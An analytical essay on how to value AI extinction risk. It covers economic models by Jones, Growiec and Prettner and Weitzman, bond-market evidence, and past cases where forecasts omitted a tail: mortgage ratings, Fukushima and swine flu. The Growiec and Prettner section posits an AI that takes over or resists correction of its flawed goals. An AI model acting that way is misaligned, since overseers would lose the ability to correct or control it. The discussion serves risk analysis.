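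*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024) defends the use of probabilities in policy. Molly Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has a stake in the question. She argues partly that numbers make people accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress. This works better for milestones than for extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favor forecasting milestones. A reader of their essay found a more serious difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

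Leaving the number out is also a problem because people can easily treat a missing probability as zero, as in the earlier example of a $10 billion AI safety bill that appeared only as a cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule, which accepts only policies that help even if the risk is negligible, has this effect. It excludes any measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, whether the chance of one is 0.01 percent or 10 percent.

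Zero is also lower than the median estimate of every group in these studies, including the skeptics. A disputed estimate can still be useful for some decisions. When the tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide another $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of eight.

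## Economic models that put catastrophe back in

A probability of catastrophe changes a decision only when someone weighs it against the benefits of AI. A few economists have built models to do this. They take the probability as an input, often from surveys like those above, and calculate how much risk a society should accept in exchange for growth, or how much it should pay to lower the risk. Their answers depend at least as much on how they value wealth and survival as on the probability itself.

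### Putting wealth and survival on one scale

Economists compare a richer future with no future by using utility, a number for how well off a person is. Each extra dollar of consumption raises utility, but by less than the one before. The increase is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is the person's current consumption and γ is their relative risk aversion, so a higher γ makes the gains shrink faster. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. People with a higher γ refuse more gambles because the possible gains mean less to them than the possible losses.

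The models also need a price for the risk of death. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks rather than certain death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly that figure when they assess safety rules.

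### Jones's choice between growth and survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, combined these ideas in a short model of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a technology that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it, but also brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. He chose the growth rate to be generous to AI and calls the risk figure "completely made up". Society has to decide how many years, T, to use it. Expected welfare is

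e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years when the annual risk is δ. The rest is the welfare of N people whose consumption starts at c₀, grows at rate g for T years and then stays at its new level forever, with later years discounted at rate ρ. N and ρ scale the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice of T.

The best policy is to continue as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If a life with 40 years remaining is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes, so v starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10.

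| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility and an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, people should use the technology for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. That is about the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today, but few people would agree to take that chance. Nobody can measure the annual risk, and if it is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never switch the technology on, even with logarithmic utility, because g/δ is then 5 and v is already 6.

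People who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to use the AI. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her consumption. She would want to start using the AI at a 2 percent annual risk, while the average American would not.

### Why infinite wealth buys so little, and longer lives buy more

The results at γ = 1 and γ = 2 differ so much because utility has a ceiling only at γ = 2. With Jones's value of life and γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. Utility is now 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so anyone who gambles on AI risks 6 to gain at most 1. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and a large enough increase in consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

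Jones tests this in a second model, where society takes the whole extinction risk on the day it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
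| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Halving each person's annual chance of dying, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, raises it by 24 points. In the model, that doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, so they can offset a risk of death directly.

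Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

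The acceptable extinction risk of 91 percent is strangely high, partly because the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and those people should accept less risk. The model also includes only two options, this AI or no AI. If medical research with safer tools could deliver some of the same cures, the AI would have to be better than that alternative too, and the acceptable risk would be lower than 29 percent.

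### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Society may not get to choose whether to build advanced AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that it is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual American GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their activity.

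Jones's model starts from a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to the welfare of future generations.

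These percentages, from the March 2025 version of the paper, seem inconsistent with the value of life it uses. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model seems to compare spending measured as a share of ten years' income with a value of life measured in single years of income, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. If costs and benefits use the same unit, even the first dollar of spending doesn't pay for itself at a 1 percent risk. It would at a risk of about 2.5 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was above that threshold and the superforecasters' was well below it, so the disputed probability matters more than Jones's simulations suggest.

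The case for some spending doesn't depend on this model. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to the distant future. Whether a program is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes and what it costs. A program that cost $100 per American and cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would provide a benefit worth $1,000 per American.

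People may not value survival this way. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that the usual figures for the value of a life come from dangers such as car crashes, where the people who pay get most of the protection. Asteroid defense is closer to AI safety, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending has cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones used for lives ten years from now.

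Chevalier suggests that the public may think extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also wait for others to pay. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how much people value survival, but better evidence of what governments will spend. AI gives governments an extra reason to hold back, since a country that limits its own AI development gives up income that its rivals can still earn.

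### Catastrophes that come later

An AI could also be safe when people first hand over control and become dangerous decades afterward. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, allows for this. From the tree of futures described earlier, they derive

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals resists correction when those goals later prove flawed. If all four are 50 percent, the total chance of doom is about 19 percent. Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive, and who puts takeover and bad goals at 30 percent each and resistance to correction at 50 percent, gets nearly the same total. A single figure for doom leaves out the chance of cornucopia, the extremely good outcome,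 which is about 6 percent in the first case and 10.5 percent in the second.

The paper describes several ways an AI takeover could end in disaster. The AI might not care about people at all. Its goal might omit something they need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them. Side effects of very fast growth, such as pollution, might build up. Or the AI might stop working after people have come to depend on it.

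Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept. Their main case assumes γ = 1.5, a 3 percent discount rate and growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, and would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

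If AI is coming anyway, a planner with logarithmic utility would permanently give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Even if the risk is only 1 percent at the takeover and another 1 percent 50 years later, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

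Growiec and Prettner's advice against building AI reverses if utility has no ceiling. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction, compared with 0.28 percent when utility has a ceiling. At γ = 0.7, expected welfare after a successful takeover is infinite, so the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave. But they warn that the decision may fall to a few company heads and politicians who are much less cautious than the public.

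The 0.28 percent limit also depends on the model's assumption that life is worth nothing at bare subsistence. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, so at γ = 1.5 a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 16 percent. The very low tolerance for risk therefore comes mostly from an extreme value of life, and not from risk aversion alone.

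The conclusion about safety spending is more robust. Under logarithmic utility, the implied value of a year of life is about 11 years of consumption, close to Jones's figure. If it were only 6 years, the planner would still give up about 15 percent of consumption to eliminate a 1 percent immediate risk. The amount is so large because a future with 30 percent annual growth is at stake. Someone who expects AI to add little to growth should pay much less.

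### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these models fix the size of the disaster. In his 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman considered what happens when nobody knows how bad it could get. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have become poor, so the answer depends on the worst outcomes.

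Suppose γ is 2, and there is a one in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a one in 1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a one in 10,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. An extra unit of consumption would be worth 100 times as much as today in the first case, 10,000 times in the second and a million times in the third. These values add 1, 10 and 100 to the average once they are multiplied by their probabilities. Each further step adds ten times more than the last, even though it is ten times less likely, so the total has no limit. In principle, people should give up almost everything to insure against such a future.

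This is the dismal theorem. Weitzman showed that such fat tails arise naturally when people must use limited data to estimate how variable outcomes are. He put a floor under consumption, linked to the value of a statistical life, so that the amount society should pay is finite rather than infinite. That amount then depends heavily on where the floor is, which ordinary evidence does little to establish.

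William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough compared with people's risk aversion. If every step in the example were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, instead of ten times, the total would be finite. The value of an extra unit of consumption also has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it did, people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and they don't. Nordhaus added that society can often learn that things are going badly and change course before the worst happens.

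An AI catastrophe fits some of these conditions better than others. The shortage of data is at least as bad as for climate change, because no AI has caused a disaster on that scale. Learning in time could also be harder, because warming takes decades, while an AI that had taken control might not let anyone correct the mistake.

But extinction doesn't satisfy the condition on consumption, because an extra unit of consumption is worth nothing to a dead person, however much it would be worth to a starving one. In Jones's model, extinction costs all of a person's remaining utility, which is large but finite, so a small enough probability of extinction justifies only a small payment to avoid it. The theorem applies more naturally to futures in which people survive in extreme poverty under an AI's control. Even then, the loss is limited because people die below some level of consumption.

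An infinite answer would be of little use. A society that had to spend without limit on AI safety would have to do the same to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, and AI might reduce those dangers as well as add its own. The theorem's practical lesson is that when the worst outcomes dominate the total, a forecaster's choice to trim the tail to simplify the arithmetic largely determines the result.

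### Disasters in market prices

Investors have money at stake, so the prices they pay might reflect how seriously they take tail risks. Economists used this idea long before AI. Over most of the twentieth century, American shares earned about 6 percentage points a year more than safe government debt, a gap too large for ordinary recessions to explain. In *The Equity Risk Premium: A Solution* (1988), Thomas Rietz proposed that investors also feared a rare collapse. Such a collapse hardly appears in American data, so models fitted to those data had left out a risk that investors took into account.

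In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Robert Barro tested the idea with records from 35 countries. He found that output per person fell by 15 percent or more about 1.7 percent of the time, mostly because of wars and depressions, and that the average fall was 29 percent. At γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth almost four times as much after a fall of that size. The possibility of such a fall raises the value of a bond that is sure to pay by about 5 percent, which lowers its interest rate by about 5 percentage points.

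Extinction has the opposite effect, because no one would be alive to collect the bond's payment. A 1.7 percent annual chance of extinction would make the same bond about 1.7 percent less valuable and raise its interest rate by about 1.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) draw the same distinction in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* An analyst who modeled extinction as a very deep depression would therefore get the direction of the interest rate change wrong.

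Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turn this into a test of AI timelines. In the simplest version, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

r = ρ + γg + m

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect and m is the annual risk of extinction. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 2 and growth of 2 percent, r is 5 percent. If everyone expected growth of 30 percent, it would be 61 percent. An annual extinction risk of 5 percent would raise it from 5 to 10 percent. People who expect to be rich have less need to save, and people who expect to be dead have no use for savings, so interest rates should rise in both cases.

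Chow and colleagues tested the part about growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. They have no comparable test for extinction. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

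A trader who thinks markets are wrong about extinction can't easily profit from that belief. Suppose she is sure that AI will kill everyone in 15 years. She can bet against 30-year bonds, but she will have time to spend her winnings only if other investors come to agree with her well before the end. She could borrow money and spend it now, but lenders want collateral, and one person's debts won't move a market worth trillions of dollars.

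This objection only partly weakens the argument of Chow and colleagues, which requires people to save less, not to collect on a bet. But the argument still requires the people who hold most of the wealth to expect extinction and act on that belief. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that large investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about extinction.

Even the argument about growth can fail. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought expensive treatments for aging, for example, people might save more to afford them.

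Long-term interest rates on US government debt have fallen around the release of new AI models, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would expect. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released models. Rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average release would mean that investors lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points.

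Faster AI progress would be an odd reason for investors to expect less growth, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the result a puzzle. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers one possible explanation. Holders of government debt gain when productivity rises, because the government would collect more tax and its debt would be safer. Alternatively, the gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or AI may make everyone less certain about the future. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The falls suggest that investors take AI seriously, but they don't show whether investors fear it.

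Comparing the prices of different assets reveals even less about extinction, because extinction would make them all worthless. Andrews and Farboodi prove that, for any two assets that pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices reflects only the futures in which money still has value. The ratio is therefore a conditional forecast, even though nobody chose to exclude the other futures.

### One decision, taken twice

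Jones's second model shows what restoring the tail does to a choice. Take his figures for γ = 2: a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, growth is 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it, and the death rate doesn't change. Discounting and mortality together reduce the weight of each later year by 2 percent. Expected welfare without AI is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

The 7 is the ceiling on utility, and the second term is what people lose by not having reached it yet. With AI, the second term shrinks to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), which raises welfare to about 341.7. A government that looked only at this baseline would adopt AI at once.

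In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. If adoption has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, welfare with AI falls to 0.95 × 341.7, or 324.6. That is just below 325, so the government should refuse.

An unconditional forecast of consumption would not have revealed the danger. After 20 years, consumption would be 1.5 times today's level without AI and 7.4 times with it. Counting extinction as zero consumption lowers the second figure only to 7.0. The decision changes because survival has its own value in the model, separate from output.

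The risk of catastrophe is also a reason to consider waiting. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut that risk from 5 percent to 1 percent (an invented figure) while the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year.

| Choice | Welfare if AI carries no risk | Welfare with the risk included |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt AI | 325.0 | 325.0 |
| Adopt it now | 341.7 | 324.6 (5% risk) |
| Wait ten years, then adopt it | 336.2 | 333.4 (1% risk) |

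Waiting only delays the benefits if we consider the baseline alone, but it is the best of the three choices once we include the risk. It would still be better than never adopting AI even if the research reduced the risk only to slightly below 4 percent.

The choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it is close. At a 3 percent risk, the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, adopting now is better than never adopting, though waiting until the risk fell to 1 percent would be better still. If AI also halved the death rate, adopting now would be better than never adopting at any risk below 29 percent. A government that used only the baseline forecast would have had no reason to make these comparisons.

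## Past cases where an excluded tail mattered

Governments and companies have often relied on baselines that left out a tail. Official inquiries have reconstructed what some of them knew at the time. Before 2008, rating agencies gave little weight to a nationwide fall in American house prices. Before 2011, a Japanese power company protected a nuclear plant against a tsunami much smaller than the one its own engineers had calculated. American health officials made the opposite mistake in 1976, when they acted on a frightening possibility without saying how likely it was.

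### Mortgage ratings before 2008

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the monthly payments on thousands of home loans. Banks divided these securities into slices called tranches. The junior tranche lost money first, and the senior tranche lost money only after the others had lost everything. Banks then pooled middle tranches from many securities into a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) and divided that into tranches too. Rating agencies gave most senior tranches their top grade, AAA, and investors took this to mean the tranches were as safe as the safest corporate bonds. Fitch, one of the three main agencies, put the chance of a AAA corporate bond defaulting within ten years at 0.19 percent (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009, *The Economics of Structured Finance*).

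Coval and colleagues show how pooling risky bonds and dividing the pool into tranches can produce a safe investment. In their example, two bonds each have a 10 percent chance of default, and the senior tranche fails only if both default. The senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing if the defaults are unrelated, but a 10 percent chance, the same as either bond alone, if the bonds always default together.

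A housing slump makes loans default together. Suppose each bond has a 5 percent chance of default in ordinary times and a 55 percent chance in a slump, and that a slump is 10 percent likely. Each bond still defaults 10 percent of the time overall, but both default 3.25 percent of the time, nearly always because of a slump. An analyst who ignored slumps would put the risk of a single bond at 5 percent, half the true figure, and would underestimate the risk of the senior tranche even more. That tranche looks safest because it loses money only if both bonds default, and the analyst would put its risk at 0.25 percent, a thirteenth of the true figure.

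Congress set up a commission to explain the crash. Its *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Report* describes how Moody's, the largest rating agency, rated mortgage securities. The agency's model ran each loan through 1,250 scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average, and it "put little weight" on a sharp nationwide fall. Moody's staff knew their stress scenarios were too mild. When they introduced a separate model for subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) in late 2006, they gave the worst scenario extra weight. By then the agency had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

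For CDOs, Moody's also had to estimate how likely different mortgage securities were to default together. It had almost no data on this, so it asked its analysts for their opinions. The FCIC's *The CDO Machine* reports that Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the commission that they "made them up". In June 2005, Moody's revised the estimates using 20 years of data in which house prices had mostly risen (Witt 2010 gives the date). The new method treated two mortgage securities as less likely to fail together than two securities backed by car loans or credit card debt. In late 2008, Moody's made its estimates two to three times higher.

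The ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) turned out to be badly wrong. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's (S&P) had given AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12 percent chance of default within five years, but its later records showed that about 28 percent defaulted. Simpler mortgage securities did much better. Although Moody's cut 73 percent of those it had rated AAA in 2006 to junk, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) calculated that AAA mortgage securities had lost only about 2.3 percent on average by 2013. Slicing mortgage pools into tranches had given investors real protection, but slicing the middle tranches again to make CDOs gave much less, because it relied on middle tranches from different pools not failing at the same time.

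American banks had to hold five times as much capital against a security rated BBB as against one rated AAA, and many pension funds relied on ratings when buying because they had no access to data on the loans. In October 2008, the IMF estimated total losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion. CDOs built from securities like these accounted for $290 billion of that, more than any other category, according to MacKenzie's *Credit Crisis and the Sociology of Knowledge*.

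Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress that "virtually no one" had anticipated what happened, as Griffin and Tang note. Some analysts had at least considered it. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reproduce a forecast that the investment bank Lehman Brothers made in August 2005 for a pool of subprime loans:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Losses on the pool |
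|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Unnamed | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's analysts understood that falling house prices would cause heavy losses, but they thought a fall was unlikely. Even their "meltdown" scenario was too mild. It assumed a total fall of 14 percent, while American house prices eventually fell by more than a quarter. Foote and colleagues argue from evidence like this that most investors were not deceived, but made sensible decisions based on mistaken beliefs about house prices.

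If that is right, including the tail was not enough to prevent the mistake, but it made the mistake easier to correct. The probability-weighted average loss across Lehman's five scenarios is about 6 percent. An investor who thought a meltdown was 50 percent likely, and kept the relative probabilities of the other scenarios the same, could have calculated an average loss of about 11 percent. Someone who saw only a AAA rating could not have made that calculation.

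Few investors wanted to make that correction, and some officials also doubted that home prices would crash. In 2004, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, warned of defaults among subprime borrowers but called a nationwide plunge in home prices unlikely, according to the US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The economist Mark Zandi told the FCIC (2010) that people who questioned the boom once or twice soon lost "complete credibility". If a crash has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says so will usually look wrong for a decade or more.

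### The design wave at Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear plant must be able to withstand a "design-basis" accident without releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. Regulators have judged more severe, "beyond-design-basis" accidents too unlikely for the plant to have to withstand, though operators may still prepare to limit the damage. Engineers have to set a limit because no plant can survive everything. For a tsunami, the limit is a wave height, so a forecast that the plant will be safe applies only to waves below that height.

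The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) opened Fukushima Daiichi in 1971. Official inquiries later pieced together how its estimates of the highest wave had changed:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest wave recorded nearby, after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method based on known earthquakes | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
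| 2008 | Trial calculation based on an earthquake in the year 869 | about 9 m |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 m at the shore, up to about 15 m on the site |

Four of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 4, stood on ground 10 meters above sea level. A 9-meter wave would have threatened the seawater pumps below them, and a 15-meter wave would have flooded the reactor buildings. TEPCO made the higher of its 2008 calculations because a government panel had concluded in 2002 that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, which had no record of one. The panel estimated the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and about 6 percent for any particular stretch.

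A 6 percent chance in 30 years is about 0.2 percent a year. Under international guidelines, an existing reactor should have less than a 0.01 percent chance a year of serious core damage. Even if only one in ten such earthquakes sent water over the site, the risk from flooding alone would have been about 0.02 percent a year, twice that limit.

TEPCO's managers decided in 2008 to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question further, and kept the lower design height in the meantime. They reported the 15.7-meter figure to the regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake brought down power lines to the plant, and seawater flooded the switchboard and an emergency generator, as Suzuki (2026) describes in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*. Three reactors melted down and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

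TEPCO argued that the higher tsunami estimate came from a hypothetical earthquake with no agreed model behind it. Seismologists disagreed about the panel's conclusion, and almost none expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. A new seawall would have been expensive and taken years to build, but TEPCO could have installed watertight doors or put spare generators on higher ground for much less. An estimate that is too doubtful to justify rebuilding a plant may still justify cheap precautions.

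Japan's rules made such precautions less likely. Under a regulatory guide, designers did not need to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators. This is reasonable if the lines and generators fail separately, but here, as with the mortgages, one event caused both failures at once.

Japan's parliamentary investigation commission, NAIIC, called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The Onagawa nuclear plant is one reason to take this verdict seriously. It was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of similar height, but it shut down safely. Its owner, another power company, had built it almost 15 meters above sea level decades earlier, partly because of the region's past tsunamis. So at least one company had been able to justify a higher site before the 2011 tsunami.

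### The 1976 swine flu program

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Several other recruits had caught it, and blood tests later suggested a few hundred infections on the base. In March, David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford agreed and asked Congress for $135 million.

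The next administration's health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to work out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), found that the experts had agreed only that an epidemic was possible. Their private estimates of the chance ranged from 2 to 20 percent, but nobody gave the president a number. Officials also turned the possibility into a certainty as they passed it up through the government. Ford's health secretary wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

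Stating a probability might not have stopped the program. The experts' guesses were about any epidemic, and the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been far milder than that of 1918. But if only one epidemic in ten were as severe as 1918's and killed a million people, even a 2 percent chance of an epidemic would mean 2,000 expected deaths, plus those from milder epidemics. $135 million would be a reasonable price for preventing many of them.

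A numerical estimate would have mattered more for the later decision of whether to start injections or store the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else. Supporters of immediate vaccination argued that influenza could now travel by jet and would spread faster than doctors could inject people. That argument was strong in March, but by October, when vaccination began, months had passed without an outbreak anywhere, including during the Southern Hemisphere's winter.

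Someone might have started with a 10 percent risk of an epidemic and thought that, if one was coming, it had an 80 percent chance of appearing by October. When none had appeared by then, they should have lowered their estimate to about 2 percent. Officials had never written down a starting estimate, so they had nothing to revise. They also hadn't agreed in advance what evidence would make them stop.

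More than 40 million people received the vaccine. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Later studies found roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government suspended the program in December, and the epidemic did not occur.

That outcome alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong, since an event with a 10 percent chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized how officials had decided. Experts had been too confident in theories based on little evidence, and the government had decided more in March than it needed to. It could have ordered the vaccine then and waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject people.

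### How far these cases can be trusted

These cases are famous because they went badly. If 1,000 organizations each ignore a different danger that has a 2 percent chance of happening, about 20 will suffer a disaster even if all 1,000 were right to ignore the danger, and investigators will study those 20. Nobody has counted the forecasts that left out a tail without harm, so these three failures can't show how often the practice is a mistake.

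Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events. People who were told the outcome judged it more likely, given the earlier facts, than people who weren't. TEPCO's 15.7-meter calculation stands out now, but in 2008 it was the highest of several estimates. If a pandemic had occurred in 1976, an inquiry would have found warnings just as striking in Sencer's files.

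Official inquiries aren't neutral records. HousingWire reported in *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* that the six Democrats on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission endorsed its report without the support of its four Republicans. Three of the dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, called the majority's work "more an account of bad events than a focused explanation". An inquiry's published documents and testimony are usually better evidence than its conclusions about blame.

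The largest difference between these cases and AI is that all three hazards had happened before. American house prices had fallen nationwide in the 1930s, large tsunamis had struck northeastern Japan in 869, 1896 and 1933, and influenza had caused three pandemics in the 60 years before 1976. Moody's could have used a longer record than 20 years of mostly rising prices. AI forecasters have no such record of catastrophes to consult. The cases are therefore useful evidence of how organizations handle an unwelcome estimate, but not of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

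These past cases are all disasters that people survived and could investigate. Regulators tightened the rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and Japan required its nuclear plants to prepare for accidents beyond their design limits after the 2011 Fukushima accident. People could make similar corrections after some AI catastrophes, but not after extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

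## Ways to report the tail beside the baseline

TEPCO had an estimate of a 15.7-meter tsunami for more than two years before it gave the figure to the regulator. To avoid that mistake, a forecaster has to publish the tail along with the baseline, in a form that people will interpret correctly. Central banks and governments have tried several formats, mostly for recessions and natural disasters, and all would need changes to suit AI.

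| Format | What readers see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | A central path with bands of probability around it | Anything beyond the widest band |
| Growth-at-risk | A bad growth rate, usually the 5th percentile | How much worse growth could get |
| Risk register | Rough likelihood and impact of many disasters | Differences within the top impact level |
| Scenarios without probabilities | How particular events could unfold | How likely they are |
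| Scenarios with probabilities | The overall forecast and what drives it | Outcomes that nobody listed |
| Conditional tree | Which near-term events would change a distant risk | Whatever those events leave unsettled |

### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

A fan chart draws the central forecast as a line, surrounded by shaded bands that widen over the forecast period. Each band has a stated chance of containing the outcome, often 90 percent for the widest. The Bank of England made the format well known in the 1990s, and almost three quarters of the 25 central banks in a BIS survey were using it in 2025.

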